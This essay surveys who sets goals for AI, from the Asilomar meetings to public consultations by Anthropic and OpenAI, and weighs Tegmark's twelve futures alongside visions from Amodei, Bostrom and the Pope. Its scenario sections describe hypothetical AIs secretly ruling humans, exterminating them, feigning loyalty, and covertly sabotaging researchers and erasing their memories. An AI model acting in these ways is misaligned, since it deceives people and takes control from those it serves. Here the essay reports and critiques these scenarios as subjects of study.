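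Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at Wisconsin who had been at the Puerto Rico conference, wanted a principle that outsiders could check. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, he argued that developers should disclose what their most advanced systems are for and how they work. The Asilomar list provides for explanations after a system has caused harm and in court decisions, but it doesn't require this broader disclosure. Hibbard thought a secret project would be hard to hide, because an advanced system needs a lot of processors, electricity and network capacity, and must interact with the world in order to learn. He expected companies and armies to object that they would lose their advantage over competitors, but argued that the stakes for humanity outweighed this. Enforcement would still require someone with the authority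 to make the owners of a secret project disclose it.

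## Should invited experts or the public set the goals?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose everyone who could vote on the Asilomar Principles. Biologists had set a precedent at the same venue in 1975, when they met to write safety rules for their own experiments. Critics object that the people who build a technology should not decide what it is for. Several organisations have since asked members of the public to write or revise goals for AI. The public's answers overlapped a good deal with what experts had already written, and the organisers made the final decisions. The clearest effect was that Anthropic added one principle from a public process to the rules for its Claude models.

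### Biologists at Asilomar in 1975

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a microbe altered with such combined genetic material, called recombinant DNA, could make people ill if it escaped. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences for guidelines. The next year a committee chaired by Berg called for a halt to the research until biologists understood the hazards better. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), this call led to the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

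In February 1975, 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists spent four days at Asilomar working out how to lift the moratorium. They settled on containment, with physical barriers around the laboratory and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Biologists could therefore lose a grant for ignoring them, while companies face no penalty for ignoring FLI's principles.

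The meeting gave its name to the Asilomar model, in which invited experts meet, agree on norms for their own field and publish them. Scientists admired it because laboratories became more careful and governments did not impose strict laws. Berg thought it worked because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Researchers later organised similar meetings on synthetic biology, geoengineering and human gene editing.

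Many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar in 2000 with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials to discuss whether the model still worked, and agreed that it did not. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and many scientists now had commercial interests in the results. Disputes over genetically modified food had also shown that promising safety does not satisfy people whose objections are ethical or commercial. The group wanted future meetings to include a wider range of people. FLI partly did this in 2017 by inviting economists, philosophers and lawyers, but its guest list also included far more people with money at stake than the 1975 meeting had.

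### Three charges against the 2017 conference

Blue and Hogan, who work at two Canadian universities, accuse FLI of using the Asilomar model to promote longtermism, restrict public engagement and strengthen industry's control over the rules for AI.

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. It rests largely on how many people could live in the future. If ten billion people are born every century for the next million years, 100 trillion people are still to come, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million of them on average. Blue and Hogan see longtermism as an ideology that diverts attention from people suffering now and leaves the economic system that harms them unexamined.

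The principles only partly support this charge. Only five of the 23 are about longer-term issues, and none of those requires longtermism. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to prevent a catastrophe that might happen in twenty years. Blue and Hogan point to the introduction's promise to help people "in decades and centuries ahead", but that phrase could also describe ordinary long-term planning, such as building a railway. They also think the principles assume that superintelligence will arrive, although the guests adopted the capability caution principle because they could not agree on how capable AI would become.

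The list's omissions are better evidence. It has firm wording on catastrophic risk but nothing specific on bias, so the conference gave more weight to the dangers of powerful future systems than to some harms that people were already suffering. Blue and Hogan go further, arguing that this emphasis diverts attention from present harms, but they do not measure whether it does.

Their strongest criticism is about public engagement. Members of the public could watch the talks afterwards and sign the finished principles, but they could not change the principles or add to the agenda. Blue and Hogan also list scholars who were missing, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, both known for work on racial and gender bias in AI. They overstate how narrow the meeting was, since a speaker from Human Rights Watch and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union attended. One of the absent organisations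 they name, the Distributed AI Research Institute, did not exist until Gebru founded it in 2021. But inviting more advocates would not have answered the criticism about public engagement, because FLI would still have chosen them.

Berg himself had warned about industry control in 2008. He wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". By that standard, a meeting attended by the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind was already too late. Voluntary principles also let each company judge its own conduct, which suits the companies. But Blue and Hogan describe the organisers as wealthy people and institutions who all had a financial interest in AI, and that does not fit the many academics and non-profit staff who helped to write the text. Blue and Hogan also overstate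 the contrast with 1975, because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who first cloned recombinant DNA in bacteria, later received the first biotechnology patent for that work.

FLI's later conduct also suggests that it was not acting for industry. In March 2023 it published a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Blue and Hogan reply that even this letter left the laboratories and outside experts to write the safety rules, while society got "a chance to adapt".

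The paper contains some plain mistakes. It puts the attendance at over 1,000, when the true figure was probably close to 160. It objects to the first principle because something can be undirected and still beneficial, but the principle is that researchers should aim for benefit and not just intelligence for its own sake. The paper also credits effective altruism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes it as a belief in creating wealth, when it is a movement, started by other people, for finding the most effective ways to do good. None of these mistakes weakens the main argument, which depends on who could take part in writing the principles, and the correct attendance figure strengthens it.

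### The case for experts

Experts can see some dangers years before anyone else. In 1973 hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had heard of recombinant DNA, so no survey could have found public concern about it. The biologists doing the experiments warned of the dangers and asked for a halt that slowed their own work.

Organisers of public consultations on AI have run into the same problem. When Anthropic tested a public process in 2023 without first checking that people knew something about AI, many were confused and some wrote statements unrelated to the subject. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used it. The other four in ten or so could hardly have had an opinion on how it should behave.

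Experts can estimate a risk without knowing whether people should accept it. A virologist can estimate the chance that a microbe will escape from a laboratory, but has no special authority on whether a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking for a cheaper medicine. That depends on how people value the medicine and who would bear the risk. The dispute over genetically modified food went badly for scientists partly because they explained what might happen when many people were asking what they should accept.

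Experts could describe the options and their likely effects, and a cross-section of the public could choose between them after hearing the arguments, much as a jury hears expert witnesses. Experts would still have a lot of influence, because the participants wouldn't consider any risks the experts left out. This process also takes far more time per person than a survey.

### How much say is enough?

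Not all public participation gives people power. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) places surveys on the fourth rung, consultation, where people can speak but the organisers don't have to act on what they say. Partnership and delegated power are higher up.

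People can also lose influence before a survey begins, because someone else has chosen the questions. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, and in 38 of them participants gave no feedback on the design. Blue and Hogan, though on the side that favours public engagement, fear that it could become an end in itself and a substitute for political argument about what AI is for and who profits from it.

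The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018), led by the Université de Montréal, was an early attempt to involve the public in writing general principles. A group of academics published a first draft in November 2017 with seven values, including well-being, autonomy, justice and privacy. Over the following year, more than 500 citizens, specialists and representatives of interested groups discussed it in workshops. Many workshops used imagined near-future scenarios, which gave people without technical training something concrete to argue about.

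The academic team wrote the final ten principles from reports of the discussions, without a vote on each sentence like the one FLI held at Asilomar. The new principles included solidarity, prudence and sustainable development. The Asilomar list has nothing on the environment, so the wider group did notice something the invited experts had left out. However, the academics decided how to turn months of conversation into ten principles, and a different team might have written different ones. People and organisations can sign the declaration, but like the Asilomar Principles, it binds nobody and was not written for any particular system. That makes it hard to link to a change in a deployed system.

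### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2023 experiment linked public opinion more directly to a chatbot. The company's Constitutional AI method trains a chatbot with a list of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. For each prompt in a large collection, a grading model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones picked.

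Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the experiment, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public more control over technology. The non-profit said in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it liked the method because written principles are easier to open to democratic oversight than ordinary training.

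For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the company's tools did not allow it. To screen for familiarity with AI, they required participants to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and to have read news about it in the past four months. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the screening required much more than having heard of it. The sample probably leaned towards people already interested in AI.

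Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can then add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible for a chatbot to carry out, which left 275.

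This moderation allowed participants to set goals for the chatbot but not for society more broadly. For example, the moderators removed a statement that would have kept AI away from people with a criminal record. That statement was about who should have the technology, so it did not belong in a chatbot's constitution. By the same reasoning, nobody could have used the process to vote for slower development or a tax on AI companies.

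To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers first used the software to group participants who tended to vote alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second group that agreed, a measure called group-aware consensus. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The last statement included scored 0.723.

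About half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, on giving all sides of an issue, and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what the chatbot should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with one of the bigger improvements on disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and a barely statistically significant difference in harmlessness, apparently in favour of Anthropic's version. The gap in harmlessness was 22 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players,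 which means the higher-rated model would win about 53 comparisons in 100. The models also differed in manner. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

None of these tests measured whether either model obeyed its constitution. Huang and colleagues said they had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) still listed it as an open question. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, although some of the public's principles had little to do with them, and later called this a likely mistake. The public's principles could therefore have a larger effect than the experiment found, or their effect could be small whatever the prompts. *C3AI* cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless,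 while specific principles mattered for finer details of behaviour.

The experimental model was never a product, but *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the release of Claude 3 in March 2024, reports that Anthropic added one principle from the public process to Claude's constitution. The principle told Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic said this lowered stereotype bias. Most of the other principles stayed as the company had published them in May 2023.

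In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on it. It planned to keep consulting experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, and did not mention another public vote.

### What a consensus rule leaves out

Collective Constitutional AI multiplied the agreement rates of different groups, which keeps a large group from outvoting a small one, as intended. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe it as a kind of majority rule. However, the multiplication can also exclude what a small group cares about most.

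Suppose 1,000 people vote, 700 in group A and 300 in group B, and many people in B speak a minority language at home.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be friendly | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| The AI should work as well in minority languages as in English | 60% | 98% | 71% | 0.59 | Dropped |
| The AI should put the majority's traditions first | 80% | 10% | 59% | 0.08 | Dropped |

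All three statements would pass under majority rule. The consensus rule protects group B from the third, but it also rejects the second, which 71 per cent of all voters support.

As at Asilomar, the votes don't measure how much people care. Suppose the language principle is worth 10 points to each of the 294 people in B who support it, because without it they can barely use the system. Everyone else gains 1 point from a principle they agree with and loses 1 from a principle they don't. The language principle is then worth 2,940 + 420 − 280 − 6 = 3,074 points, and friendliness is worth 860 − 140 = 720, so the rule has kept friendliness even though it matters less. In effect, a principle needs support from both groups, so either group can block something the other needs.

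The number of groups also affects which statements pass. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85 per cent support in each to reach 0.723. If the software had found four groups, it would have needed about 92 per cent in each, and friendliness would have failed as well. The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, so 0.723 does not mark the point where the public agrees.

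In the real experiment, people with disabilities did well because plenty of people without disabilities supported them. The failed statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Many people would call the choice between these priorities one of the main questions in politics, and the constitution left it open. Like FLI's 90 per cent threshold, the score works well for finding what people have in common but gives no guidance on what to do when they disagree. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had left trade-offs between principles to the model.

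Organisers could instead give each person 100 points to divide among the statements, so that someone in group B could spend most of them on language. But people might then exaggerate their preferences by spending nothing on principles they expect to pass anyway. The researchers also considered keeping every statement and using those with higher scores more often in training. That would have given the language principle some influence, though less than the friendliness one.

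### OpenAI's collection of public views

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a long document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 it reported asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries what they thought of the behaviour those rules produce. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English, although they could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec.

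OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, chance alone would produce 50 per cent, so this is a fair amount of agreement but far from complete. The figure also depends on how the model interprets rules that are often ambiguous. OpenAI noted that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which might have biased its reading of the rules towards what people like.

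People agreed most with the rules on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn the disagreements into proposals, researchers read the answers and had a model search them for patterns and suggest new wording. The researchers caught things the model missed, such as the importance people placed on noticing indirect hints of suicidal intent, but they could not have read a million people's answers. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt, and the company did not check with the participants that it had understood them.

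One change OpenAI adopted, more a clarification than a change of policy, concerned political writing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the old and new wording. The old rule already allowed general persuasive political content. The new one states that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its subject, including a particular politician or party. The new wording also appears in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

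According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI did not adopt two more consequential proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political messages tailored to particular people or groups, and a large share wanted them to write erotica for consenting adults. The October version still ruled out both in most circumstances. OpenAI said it was being cautious about targeted messages because its models were getting better at persuasion, and that it was looking for ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings.

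OpenAI asked people what they wanted as users, then considered on their behalf what they might want as citizens. Its report acknowledges that participants judged answers one at a time, without weighing wider effects such as mass political manipulation or the safety of children. A person might like a campaign letter written for her and still oppose letting every party send ten million of them. So the company had good reason not to treat the rankings as instructions. But it could also have described those wider effects to the participants and asked again, to find out whether the public agreed with its decision.

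It is hard to tell whether this changed any product. OpenAI changed the document, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's deployed models do not yet fully follow it. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several inputs. OpenAI had also said that it was less likely to adopt public proposals for higher-priority rules, so people outside the company have the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

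### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has continued without tying itself to one developer. Its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, are online consultations, each with around 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Participants answer survey questions and write replies in their own words, which other participants vote on. The organisers can see which replies win support across countries, age groups and religions, and publish the data.

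Consulting people in 60 countries reaches many whom the other projects missed. Everyone in the Anthropic experiment lived in the United States, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Repeating the exercise also lets researchers follow how opinions change as people get used to AI, which a single vote cannot do. But 1,000 people spread over 60 countries would be about 17 per country, far too few to show what people in any one country want.

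The dialogues produce a record of opinion rather than a constitution, so there is no developer's version to compare it with, and any effect on a deployed model is hard to trace. Developers can use the results without saying so, or ignore them. But the organisers can ask about things that neither company's exercise could settle, such as who should control AI and how its benefits should be shared.

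## What kinds of future have people been asked to choose between?

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how a chatbot should behave. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked what sort of world people want if machines become far more intelligent than humans. He described 12 possible futures in a book, and thousands of people answered an accompanying online survey. FLI later held a contest for hopeful visions of the year 2045, and a company head, a philosopher and a pope have published their own ideas of a good outcome. Scenarios like these help people notice what they value, but their answers depend heavily on which futures they are offered. Tegmark's list, for example, has no future in which life goes on roughly as it does now.

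### Asking what should happen

Some experts think AI will lead to doom by default, and others think a wonderful outcome is virtually guaranteed. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, calls it "a trick question" to ask which of them is right, because the future is not yet settled. If a more advanced alien civilisation were on its way to Earth, people could only wonder what would happen, since they would probably have no influence over the outcome. But people are building AI themselves. He therefore thinks they should ask what they want to happen and work towards it, because "if we don't know what we want, we're unlikely to get it".

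This is a good argument about humanity as a whole, but it is weaker for any one person. A nurse in Manila has about as much say over what a laboratory in California trains next as she would over an alien fleet. Tegmark (2017) opens with a story in which a secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to dominate the economy, the news and finally elections, until a single organisation runs the world. Most voters feel that their lives are improving, but nobody has asked them whether they want any of it. Knowing what you want helps only if you can act on it, for example through a law, a treaty or an election.

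Forecasts still matter, because there is little point in choosing a future that cannot happen or would not last. Tegmark discusses this problem for several of his scenarios.

Before describing them, he puts seven questions to the reader:

1. Should there be superintelligence?
2. Should humans still exist, or should machines replace them, merge with them or simulate them?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
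4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should people try to maximise good experiences, minimise suffering or leave both to sort themselves out?
6. Should life spread into space?
7. Does a civilisation need a purpose you sympathise with, or is it enough that its members seem content?

Tegmark recommends writing down answers first and checking after the chapter whether they have changed.

### The 12 scenarios

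A cyborg is a person whose body is partly machine, and an upload is a mind copied from a brain into a computer.

| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Who is in control? | Do humans survive? | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Property owners, above all the AIs | Yes, at least for a time | Any protection from poverty or cruelty beyond property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | Yes | Self-government and real challenges |
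| Egalitarian utopia | No | Humans | Yes | Private property, and any rights for the robots that do the work |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Humans, except that the AI blocks any rival to itself | Yes, unless they destroy themselves | Everything else that superintelligence could have provided |
| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in secret | Yes | Help that would give the AI away, and the truth about who is in charge |
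| Enslaved god | Yes, in confinement | The people who hold the AI | Yes, if those people are wise | Safety from misuse, and the AI's freedom if it is conscious |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI | No | Humanity |
| Descendants | Yes | AI | No, but the last generation dies content | Humanity, and any way to check that the AIs keep its values |
| Zookeeper | Yes | AI | Some | Freedom and dignity |
| 1984 | No | A worldwide surveillance state run by humans | Yes | Political freedom, and the benefits of advanced AI |
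| Reversion | No | Humans with early medieval technology | About 100 million | Modern technology and most of the people alive |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No | Humanity |

Three of the AIs that rule over living humans differ mainly in which human needs they serve. The zookeeper provides food, safety and enough variety to keep its humans interesting to watch. The benevolent dictator adds education and fun. The protector god hides because it is trying to give people a sense of meaning.

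Other scenarios differ less than they seem to. Humans die out in both the "descendants" and "conquerors" scenarios, but most people would much prefer the first, because every human gets a lovable robot child and dies proud of it. Tegmark points out that over the billions of years that follow, the two differ only in how the last human generations felt. The robot children might also be pretending, and waiting for their parents to die before they turn the planet into paper clips.

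### The benevolent dictator

In the benevolent dictator scenario, a single superintelligence has ended poverty and disease, and nobody has to work. Its designers gave it a subtler idea of human flourishing than the happiness people report, which it could have maximised by putting everyone on a morphine drip. The superintelligence divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as learning, art, parties, wilderness, computer games and individual religions. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on hurting people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. Everyone has a bracelet or implant that can watch, punish, sedate or execute them.

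Tegmark writes that anyone who suffers in this world does so by free choice, but one of his examples suggests otherwise. Two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving for ever, never again seeing any friends who stay behind. They did choose, but only between two penalties for something most readers of the book would not consider wrong. If the AI scrapped the rule, the sector's devout residents would lose the community they wanted. So even an all-powerful AI that wants everyone to be happy has to put some people's values ahead of others'.

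Some residents would like to govern themselves, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others want more children than the AI allows. Many eventually find life pleasant but meaningless, since the AI already knows any law of physics a scientist might rediscover, and everyone understands that climbing a cliff is just entertainment. By the standards in Gabriel's list, the dictator does very well at satisfying preferences. Whether it serves people's interests depends on whether they have an interest in running their own lives, even if they make mistakes.

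### The egalitarian utopia

The egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, has no superintelligence. Its economy extends the logic of free software to physical things. Everyone can have a program because copying it costs almost nothing, and houses and cars also become almost free if robots can build them from free designs, using recycled materials and nearly free energy. People abolish patents and copyright and share their ideas. To prevent hoarding, the government gives each person a monthly income to spend on goods and rent. Brain expects invention to speed up because people who no longer need to earn a living can work on whatever interests them.

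One of Tegmark's two objections concerns the robots that do nearly all the work. They seem quite intelligent, yet people assume they feel nothing and give them no rights. He compares this to the American South, where white people were better off because slaves worked for them. The comparison depends on whether the robots are conscious, because robots that aren't conscious are closer to washing machines than to slaves.

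He also doubts that this world would last. Most people in the novel have a brain implant called Vertebrane, which connects them to a shared network. Some live almost entirely in virtual reality and leave the system to feed and wash their bodies. They would have good reason to upload their minds to live longer, and an uploaded mind can be expanded until it becomes superintelligent. Brain never explains why nobody has already built a superintelligence in some other way.

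Tegmark presents this as a world where people are masters of their own destiny. But the implant can also monitor what people see and hear, and take control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime. Tegmark mentions this in passing and does not count it among the downsides. In this respect the free society resembles the dictatorship, so a reader who rejects the dictator because of the bracelet should probably object to the implant too.

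### The gatekeeper

Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded FLI with Tegmark, suggested a way to keep such a society from drifting into superintelligence. People would build one superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent another from being built, while interfering as little as possible. It might start by spreading stories about the value of human independence. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. It could even erase the relevant memories without their noticing.

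Supporters could say that the gatekeeper keeps humans in charge and protects them from every disaster a rival superintelligence might cause. Tegmark expects many religious people to prefer it to building a machine with godlike powers. Critics could say that it permanently limits what humanity can become. If people could reach other stars only with a superintelligence's help, they would be confined to the Solar System forever. The gatekeeper also does nothing except prevent a second superintelligence, so it would not intervene in a genocide or a nuclear war.

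A gatekeeper is also technically difficult to build, because its goal must stay exactly the same while it repeatedly redesigns itself, a problem that the 2015 research agenda listed as a long-term priority. Anyone who can solve this problem could probably build a more helpful machine as well, and no one should build a gatekeeper without solving it. A gatekeeper therefore suits only people who trust their engineers to get one simple goal right but not a complicated one. Even then, one generation would be making a decision for all later generations that they could not reverse.

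### The survey that went with the book

Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), an article on FLI's website, invited everyone to take part, because creating a future that benefits many people meant including "as many voices as possible". It asked when AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks and whether that would be good. It also asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should control it if it arrived, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious or a "zombie" that can only pretend to be. Other questions covered what a future civilisation should strive for, whether life should spread into space, and which of the 12 scenarios came closest to an ideal society.

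The article shows the answers of the first 14,866 people, but its text gives no percentages and draws no conclusions from them. The answers would be hard to interpret anyway, partly because respondents may have understood the scenarios differently. For anyone who hadn't read the chapter, FLI provided Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), which summarizes each scenario in one or two sentences. Its entry for the benevolent dictator says that most people view the strict rules as a good thing, and leaves out the bracelets. It describes reversion as a return to a society "in the style of the Amish", but in the book, an engineered pandemic first kills everyone who knows any science or technology, and robots then demolish the cities. Someone who wanted a quieter life could easily choose the summary's version and be appalled by the book's. The descriptions changed further as other people passed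 them on. Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post about the book, lists only ten scenarios and describes "reversion" as the surveillance state from "1984".

The larger problem is that respondents chose to take part, so their answers cannot be projected onto a population. *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence* (Diana, 2018) shows one way people reached the survey. Diana came across FLI while reading Tegmark's book, then posted a link on his blog about technology and the future. People with no interest in AI were unlikely to see it.

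Suppose that 30 per cent of a country of ten million people want superintelligence. These enthusiasts read more about AI, so 1 in 1,000 of them takes the survey, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The sample then has 3,000 enthusiasts and 700 others, which puts support at 81 per cent. Tripling the number of respondents in each group would not change that figure. The survey could just as easily understate support, if people who fear superintelligence were more likely to respond.

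A random sample of 14,866 people would usually come within one percentage point of the true figure, but FLI's survey did not select its respondents randomly, so its size does not guarantee that precision. Pollsters can correct for known imbalances by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. *Appendix B*, from a survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports answers weighted this way to represent American adults. Weighting by age or income would not have fixed FLI's survey, though, because respondents of every age were probably more interested in AI than others of the same age.

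Pew Research Center (2018) described its own collection of expert opinions on AI and the future of humans as a "non-scientific canvassing". Such an exercise can turn up views and reasons that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how common they are. That is why later polls, including Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, aimed to describe the adult population.

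### Hopeful worlds for 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited more open-ended answers through a worldbuilding contest. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for detailed pictures of a future that was both plausible and "aspirational", as the host put it in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*. Worldbuilding means working out how an invented place functions, as novelists and screenwriters do. Entrants had to write a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045, stories about a day in someone's life, a creative work and answers to questions about how their world operated.

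The timeline was the hardest part to fake, because an entrant who wrote that poverty had ended by 2045 also had to describe what happened in earlier years, such as 2031. Tegmark says much less about how the world might reach each of his scenarios.

Entrants could choose their own idea of a good world. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes a comic about a left-wing utopia where citizens picked by lottery govern and AI lets people talk to animals. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" replacing today's political divisions. A team that included researchers from two Cambridge centres won second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In their world, called "Core Central", a single AI system becomes the basis of government and countries gradually matter less, as two of the team explained on the FLI podcast *Imagine a World*. A central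 AI that governs everyone is also the main feature of the benevolent dictator scenario, which Tegmark had described with obvious unease five years earlier.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Worldbuilding Competition* required entrants to assume that by 2045 artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, has existed for at least five years. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there have been no major wars or global catastrophes. Entrants could describe almost any society except one that had decided against AGI. The rules also excluded the dangers FLI worried about most. That makes sense for an exercise meant to find out what people hope for, but the winning worlds are not evidence that those hopes are realistic. A later FLI contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, asked for creative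 works about the risks of advanced AI and drew more than 180 entries.

### Health, meaning and dignity

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote mostly about what AI could cure in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He thinks they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes for economic growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries, which would make their economies about six times as large after ten years.

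Amodei mainly wants AI to bring freedom from disease, mental illness and poverty, together with democracy. Almost everyone wants the first three, so his vision avoids many of the disagreements that Tegmark's scenarios provoke. His politics are more controversial. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and use it both to limit their rivals and to win other countries over, but people in Beijing would not consider this a benefit to all of humanity. He also heads a company that would sell the technology, which is a reason to check his medical forecasts against those of people with no financial stake in it, though not to reject them.

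In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins roughly where Amodei stops. He assumes that people have solved the technical and political problems, and asks what they would do all day and how their lives could still have a purpose when nothing needs doing. Losing jobs is the easier problem, because people could fill the time with hobbies. The harder one is that many hobbies would also lose their point. There is less reason to go running if a pill keeps you just as fit, and less reason to browse in shops if an AI knows what you will like. Bostrom looks for things that would still be worth having, such as pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, the invented goals of games, and ties to other people and to traditions. Such ties can still give people reasons to act, since nobody else can keep a promise you made to your grandmother.

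Tegmark raised the same worry about the benevolent dictator, but Amodei is less troubled by it. He thinks it is probably a mistake to find a task meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play it although computers have been far stronger for decades. But chess players compete against each other, and it is less clear that a medical researcher would spend ten years looking for a cure that a machine could find within days.

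Pope Leo XIV devoted a 2026 encyclical, a formal teaching letter, to AI. Soon after his election in May 2025, he had already told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. He said AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour, the goods he wants to secure. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because they are clever or useful, so they keep it even if a machine outperforms them. For believers at least, this directly answers part of Bostrom's problem.

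A Vatican note on AI from January 2025, issued under Pope Francis, warns against letting technology increasingly replace human work, because work helps people to grow and to take part in society. A translator who lost her job to AI but received a generous income for life would be doing well by Amodei's main measures, especially if AI had also cured her arthritis. Bostrom would want to know how she spends her time. On the Vatican's view, she would have lost a way to grow and take part in society that the income doesn't replace. Tegmark's more pleasant scenarios mostly treat the end of necessary work as a gain, so his list has no obvious option for someone who thinks a good society should keep people in work.

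### Is choosing from a list a good method?

Scenarios make people face trade-offs that principles let them avoid. Nearly everybody would sign both "reduce suffering" and "respect freedom". In the benevolent dictator scenario, people suffer much less but are also much less free, and anyone judging it has to decide whether that is worth it. At Asilomar, FLI's guests had reached 90 per cent agreement on each of 23 principles. When Tegmark tried his scenarios on friends and colleagues, he found "no consensus whatsoever", probably because the scenarios revealed disagreement that already existed. People who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it.

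Asking people to pick one scenario from a list can also produce a misleading winner. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 pick the benevolent dictator, 25 the egalitarian utopia, 20 the enslaved god and 15 the gatekeeper. The dictator comes first, although 60 people chose a world where humans are in charge. Asking people to rank the scenarios would help, and Tegmark does invite readers to do this in the book.

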